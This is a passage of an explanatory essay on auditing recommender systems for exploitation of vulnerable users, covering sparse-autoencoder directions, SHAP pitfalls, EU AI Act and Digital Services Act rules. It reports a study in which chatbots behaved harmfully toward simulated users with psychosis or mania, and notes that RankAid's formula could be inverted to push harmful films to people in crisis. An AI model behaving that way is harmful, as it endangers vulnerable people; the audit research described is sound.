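The test favoured the method, because the synthetic users were mixtures of separate patterns, which is the structure the method looks for. The patterns were mostly hobbies and tastes, and a vulnerability may not form such a distinct pattern. Kozaczuk and colleagues also tested the method on real purchase records from about 5,000 Americans. They used the named directions to look for people who had recently had a child or moved house, and the top-ranked users included about five times as many of them as a random selection would have. The researchers warn that this makes it easier for anyone with the embeddings and some example histories to infer sensitive traits. They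 add that naming a sensitive direction also makes it possible to exclude it.

Someone still has to decide what a named direction means. A direction labelled "buys game credits late at night" could reflect a compulsion or a night shift. Someone must also show that the recommender uses the direction, and researchers have begun to test this by altering directions and observing the recommendations. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025), raising one direction increased the share of Westerns but not of any other genre.

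The effect can be much weaker. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a recommender on Amazon fashion data and found six directions associated with women's clothing. For 50 users, they increased the strength of these directions by 50%, which raised the share of women's items from 53% to 54%. Halving the strength lowered the share to 52%. About 97% of each list stayed the same. They didn't alter six arbitrary directions for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of a one-point change is due to what these six represent. Low impulse control is probably harder to detect from purchases than a preference for women's clothes, and an auditor would need many more users to detect its influence.

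### Does the model rely on telling features?

The remaining test needs no diagnosed users. A feature attribution method estimates how much each input contributed to the model's predictions, and a psychologist checks the most important inputs for signs of a vulnerability. SHAP, one of the methods named in the paper, starts from the model's average score and reveals a user's features one at a time, recording how much each changes the score. Because these changes depend on the order of the features, SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

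Conditional SHAP, one version of SHAP, fills in hidden features with values typical of people who share the features already revealed. Suppose a recommender scores people only on their past purchases, and the average score is 10%. People who are active at night buy more, and their average score is 16%. Revealing a user's night-time activity first raises the expected score by 6 percentage points, while revealing it after the purchases changes nothing. Conditional SHAP averages the two changes and attributes 3 points to night-time activity, although the model never uses it.

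*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves this result for two features and shows that the sign can flip. If people active at night bought less and averaged 6%, the same unused feature would get −2 points. Another version of SHAP ignores correlations when it fills in missing feature values. It gives unused features no credit, but it may test the model on feature combinations that hardly any real person has. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), this also distorts the attributions of correlated features.

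Even when the model uses both of two correlated features, their order on the list may be arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two features are strongly correlated and similarly important, an audit of a single trained model is no better than chance at establishing which one the model relies on more. Retraining with a different random starting point can reverse the order. The paper proposes training many versions of the model and combining their attributions, which would be hard for an auditor who has been given only one finished recommender.

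The psychologist's task would be hard even with a perfect list. Night-time activity could point to depression, a newborn baby or a job in a bakery. A music service might infer low mood from hundreds of songs that each contribute a little, none of which would look suspicious or rank near the top.

### Why fairness methods fit poorly

Computer scientists have many methods for finding and reducing differences between groups, but Strümke and colleagues expect difficulties in applying them to vulnerable people. A fairness metric needs an exactly defined group, and many mental health conditions lack exact boundaries. De-biasing methods, which adjust a model to distribute its decisions more evenly, reduce its accuracy somewhat. The researchers think these methods work for small differences but would fail where most of the people targeted are vulnerable.

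Most group fairness metrics also assume that the decision is desirable, such as an invitation to a job interview, and measure whether each group gets its share. But a group hardly benefits from getting an equal share of casino advertisements. In the invented example, the recommender could mark 9.5% of each group as likely buyers and keep its total at 950. About 48 people with low impulse control would still get the advertisement, along with about 158 other people who did not get it before.

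## Who could run the tests, and what the law requires

Comparing groups, training Model C and probing a network all require data about people already labelled as vulnerable. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor would have to collect more information about mental health to find out whether companies misuse it. They consider such data sets too risky to create, store and use, even for an audit.

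### The case for building Model C

They still defend building Model C, which would have to learn from diagnostic information. Critics have argued that nobody should develop models that detect sensitive characteristics, because someone will abuse them. The three reply that deployed models may already have this ability, by accident or in secret, and they consider that a far greater danger. They add that a ban on such research wouldn't stop dishonest actors and could prevent work that helps patients, such as predicting relapses.

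This is only partly convincing. A recommender's hidden representation of low impulse control serves one company's target, and even that company can't easily read it. But anyone with a copy of Model C and suitable behaviour records could use it to list people with low impulse control and sell the list to a casino.

Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl do not settle who should develop such models, who should use them to test deployed systems, or whether anyone may distribute them. They also leave open whether Model C itself counts as sensitive information because of what it has learned. They firmly reject only one arrangement, in which every platform asks its users about their mental health in order to train such a model.

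Consent would solve part of the problem. A regulator could recruit volunteers willing to share their diagnoses, as Eichstaedt and colleagues did. It could then run their behaviour records through the platform's model on the platform's premises and take away only the totals for each group. That comparison wouldn't need Model C. But volunteers may differ from people who refuse, and someone in a manic phase may be unable to give valid consent.

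### Simulated users

Instead, the paper suggests synthetic data, which a program would generate from psychological descriptions of a vulnerability. Medical researchers were already exploring such data as a way to train models without storing patients' records.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to audit nine chatbots. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment) and wanted one of six things, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. A language model played each of the 30 resulting profiles three times with each chatbot, which made 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another language model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to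 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores were highest for users with psychosis and mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they rose as conversations went on. The chatbots behaved significantly better towards simulated users who wanted the same six things but were psychologically healthy. This is the group comparison from the 2023 paper, done without collecting anyone's diagnosis. Scores also differed widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, while Grok 4 had the worst scores. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

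The researchers asked 27 clinicians to rate 488 of the exchanges, and the clinicians found 80% of them broadly plausible or genuine. Their ratings of concerning behaviour correlated at 0.49 with the automatic scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between two clinicians was only 0.41, so the automatic scores matched clinicians' ratings at least as well as those ratings matched one another, but neither figure is high. The researchers also instructed the simulated users to provoke a safety failure, so the scores don't measure how often real patients encounter one. Weilnhammer and colleagues call these users approximations that nobody has calibrated against real patients.

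Recommenders would be harder than chatbots to audit with synthetic users. A language model can turn a description of depression into plausible messages to a chatbot, but a recommender responds to thousands of clicks and pauses, so the auditor has to know beforehand how depressed people click and pause. The auditor could give synthetic users the extra night-time phone use that Wang and colleagues measured, but the platform's model may rely on a pattern that no psychologist has noticed. The audit could therefore catch a recommender that exploits known symptoms, but a clean result would be only weak evidence that a recommender doesn't exploit depressed users.

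### Protection requires the same inference

A company that wanted to protect vulnerable users might also have to identify them. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose RankAid, a method that takes a recommender's scores and adjusts them for users at risk of suicide. For a user u and a film i, the new score is:

max(0, rel − αvρ + βvτ)

Here rel is the original score, v is the user's vulnerability from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis), ρ is the risk the film poses, and τ is its potential to comfort. The operator sets α and β, which control how strongly the method penalises risky films and promotes comforting ones. The researchers set both to 0.2 and had a language model estimate ρ and τ from each film's title, genres and synopsis.

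The thriller *Copycat* received a risk of 0.7 and a comfort value of 0.3, while *Toy Story* received 0.05 and 0.85. Suppose a recommender gives *Copycat* 0.80 and *Toy Story* 0.60 for some user. If v is 0, the scores stay the same. If v is 1, *Copycat* falls to 0.72 and *Toy Story* rises to 0.76, so *Toy Story* now ranks higher.

In a simulation on a public set of film ratings, harmful films made up 9.2% of the top ten recommendations without the adjustment and disappeared once v reached 0.56. The recommendations also matched users' tastes less well, as a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.220 to 0.162, and to 0.150 when v was 1. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues raised v step by step instead of basing it on users' states of mind because, they note, no public data set combines viewing histories with diagnoses. Whether the adjusted list would help anyone in a crisis remains untested.

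RankAid relies on another program to estimate v. An operator with this estimate could make α and β negative, and the same formula would then show the most harmful films to the people in the worst condition. RankAid would also fail two of the 2023 paper's tests, because it treats vulnerable users differently and uses a measure of their vulnerability. An auditor therefore has to check both whether a system has this information and how the system uses it.

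The operator could avoid inferring who is vulnerable by setting v to 1 for everyone. In the simulation, that would remove harmful films from every user's top ten and lower ranking quality by about a third. Few companies would do this voluntarily, but the option shows that operators need to identify vulnerable people partly because they want to leave everyone else's recommendations unchanged.

### Access and incentives

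Researchers outside a company usually can't access its recommender or its users' data. Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl don't expect companies to open proprietary systems to research groups, and they conclude that only regulators and supervisory authorities can demand access.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The AI Office can inspect an operator's premises, order the operator to give it access to a system and explain it, and fine an operator that refuses. It can also appoint outside experts, who could include the psychologists the 2023 paper proposes involving.

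Access to a model doesn't provide the labels. The same regulation lets companies process sensitive data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias in any kind of AI system, but only where this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not work. This condition is close to the 2023 paper's preference for synthetic data. The company must not share the sensitive data with other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The permission applies to companies, so a regulator who wanted to collect diagnoses would need another legal basis. It doesn't require companies to look for bias. The deletion rule doesn't mention models trained on the data, so it doesn't settle whether a company may keep Model C.

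Strümke and colleagues expect that even better methods will not detect all exploitation, because companies rarely reveal who sees which content and information about people's mental states should not be public. They therefore argue that protecting vulnerable people requires social and financial incentives, as well as understanding how exploitation works and detecting it. They do not say what these incentives should be.

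Strümke and Slavkovik had already worked on a related problem. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes a developer who notices that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting it may make the product perform worse, and a manager may threaten to replace anyone who insists. Society would benefit if every developer refused such work, but anyone who refuses alone risks losing their job. Companies face a similar problem, since one that gives up a profitable practice can lose business to competitors that keep it.

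Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai propose making AI development a single profession, modelled on medicine. Developers of medium- and high-risk systems would need a licence, national organisations would keep registers and maintain a code of ethics, and a developer who broke the code could lose the licence. A manager would gain little by replacing a developer who refused to break it, because the next licensed developer would have to refuse too. They concede that it is hard to define who counts as an AI developer, and that professional codes may have less effect than they hope.

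The proposal suits the hiring tool better than the recommender. The hiring tool's developer knows about the discrimination, whereas an engineer whose recommender has learned to exploit insomnia may see only that watch time has gone up. A professional code would help with the recommender only if it required developers to look for exploitation. The licence might not cover the recommender, because recommending films or songs is not among the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act.

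### What the AI Act prohibits

The 2023 paper was written before the AI Act became law, and it cites "article 15" of the Commission's 2021 proposal for a list of prohibited practices. The prohibitions were in Article 5, and remain there in the final Act. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The intended reference was probably recital 15, an introductory paragraph about manipulative and exploitative uses of AI. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't impose obligations by themselves.

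Two of the prohibitions are relevant here, and I quote them from *Article 5*, a copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system has the objective or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of people by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

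Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". This ban also applies only if the system's objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially and significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

The second prohibition fits the paper's concern better because it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". The 2021 proposal covered only systems that exploited a vulnerability "in order to" distort behaviour, which would have excluded most accidental exploitation. The final wording also covers systems that have this effect without being designed for it. Recital 29, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, adds that a company need not intend to cause significant harm. But it leaves room for a defence when the distortion results from outside factors that the company could neither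 reasonably foresee nor control. An operator might argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model would learn. That argument is weaker now that researchers have described the mechanism, and weaker still if the operator never checked what its model had learned.

Whether the AI Act covers depression depends on what counts as a disability. Recital 29 refers to the European Accessibility Act of 2019, whose definition includes long-term mental impairments that, together with various barriers, may hinder full participation in society. Lasting depression or bipolar disorder can meet this definition, but a sleepless week after a break-up can't. A passing state may still count if it results from a lasting condition, because the AI Act covers vulnerabilities "due to" a disability. On that reading, a manic phase exploited by a casino recommender would be a vulnerability due to bipolar disorder.

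Low impulse control without a diagnosis would probably not qualify, and it is unclear whether gambling addiction would. The category of social or economic situation is unlikely to cover these cases, since the recital's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. Young age is the easiest case in law because the Act names it, although it fits the paper's psychological definition poorly. Someone outside all these groups, such as the man who becomes attached to a chatbot after a trauma, would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

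The harm threshold is another obstacle. Under recital 29, significant harm includes sufficiently important damage to physical or psychological health or to finances, and small harms can add up over time. That could cover a feed in which no single video does much damage. But none of the paper's four tests measures harm, so an authority that found a representation of depression in a model would still have to show that the system distorted people's behaviour and was likely to cause them significant harm. Under the same recital, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation.

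In February 2025 the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* to help authorities apply Article 5. The guidelines are not binding, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses on its page *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case individually.

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. About a year after they began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them and that responsibility was split among many national bodies. Giving the AI Office sole charge of the largest platforms should reduce that fragmentation, though national authorities still mostly oversee smaller gambling sites and games.

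The 2026 amendments left both prohibitions unchanged but added a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies even to systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A similar rule for recommenders would give companies a strong reason to test for exploitation, because they could no longer defend themselves by saying they had not intended it.

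### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms whether or not they use AI. Strümke and colleagues quote a passage on adjusting recommender systems to avoid discrimination against people in vulnerable situations, and cite it as Article 63. In the final text, the passage is in recital 94, and Article 63 lists the tasks of an advisory board. The binding rules are in other articles.

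Article 26 prohibits platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, including health data. Article 28 prohibits advertising based on profiling to users whom the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. It is unclear whether Article 26 covers a model that has learned to recognise depression from phone use at night. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the name of someone's partner can be sensitive data because it may indirectly reveal sexual orientation. That reasoning might apply to a strong proxy for depression, but is harder to apply to a weak one that is wrong about most people. Neither article covers the ranking of ordinary videos or songs.

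Very large platforms have further duties that do cover ranking. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to users' mental well-being, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must also undergo an independent audit every year (Article 37) and offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (Article 38). That version protects people without identifying them, but only if they choose it, and someone with a compulsion may be among the least likely to switch.

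Article 40 also lets researchers approved by a national authority obtain non-public data from very large platforms to study these risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. This qualifies the paper's view that only regulators can demand access. The researchers could learn which videos the platform showed to whom, but not which viewers were depressed, so they would still need volunteers willing to share a diagnosis.

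The Commission has made more progress by examining design. TikTok committed to withdrawing from the EU a programme that rewarded people for watching videos, and in August 2024 the Commission made that commitment binding. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender, breached the Digital Services Act. It also criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night. The findings are not final, and TikTok can contest them.

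This approach avoids the labelled-data dilemma, because the Commission can object to endless scrolling without knowing which users are depressed. It can also deal with a feed that makes all its users compulsive, which the paper's group comparisons would miss. But it can't show whether a model has singled out a vulnerable minority, so it doesn't replace the tests.

The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalisation that takes advantage of consumers' weaknesses. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which took just over three years for the AI Act.
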